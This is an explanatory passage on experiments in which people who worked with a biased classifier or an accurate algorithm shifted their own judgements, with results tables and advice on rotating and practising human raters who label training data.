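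New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw a partner's answer and could then change their own. The table shows how often their initial answers were "more sad".

| Partner's answers came from | Participants thought the partner was | First block of 50 | Last block of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biased classifier | An AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The biased classifier | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
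| People | An AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No clear rise (51.5% on average) | No clear rise |

Participants who worked with the classifier answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they were paired with it. Their answers then moved more than 10 percentage points towards its bias, even though they always answered before it did. Fatigue can't explain the change, because people with human partners did the same number of sets without a clear rise in "more sad" answers. Both the classifier's stronger bias and the belief that it was an AI contributed. People changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when a human partner did.

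A good model can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less.

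People underestimate this influence, so asking raters whether the model has affected them is a poor safeguard. Glickman and Sharot suggest that making people aware of the bias might help, but they did not test this. They also did not test how long the bias lasts, so it is unclear whether a week away from the model would restore a rater's judgement.

Replacing the raters would remove a bias learned from the model, but new raters bring biases of their own. The 50 people who supplied the original training labels had no contact with a model, yet they answered "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% afterwards. A team that brings in new raters every round would keep collecting these less accurate early answers. It would do better to let new raters practise without the model first and leave their practice answers out of the training data.
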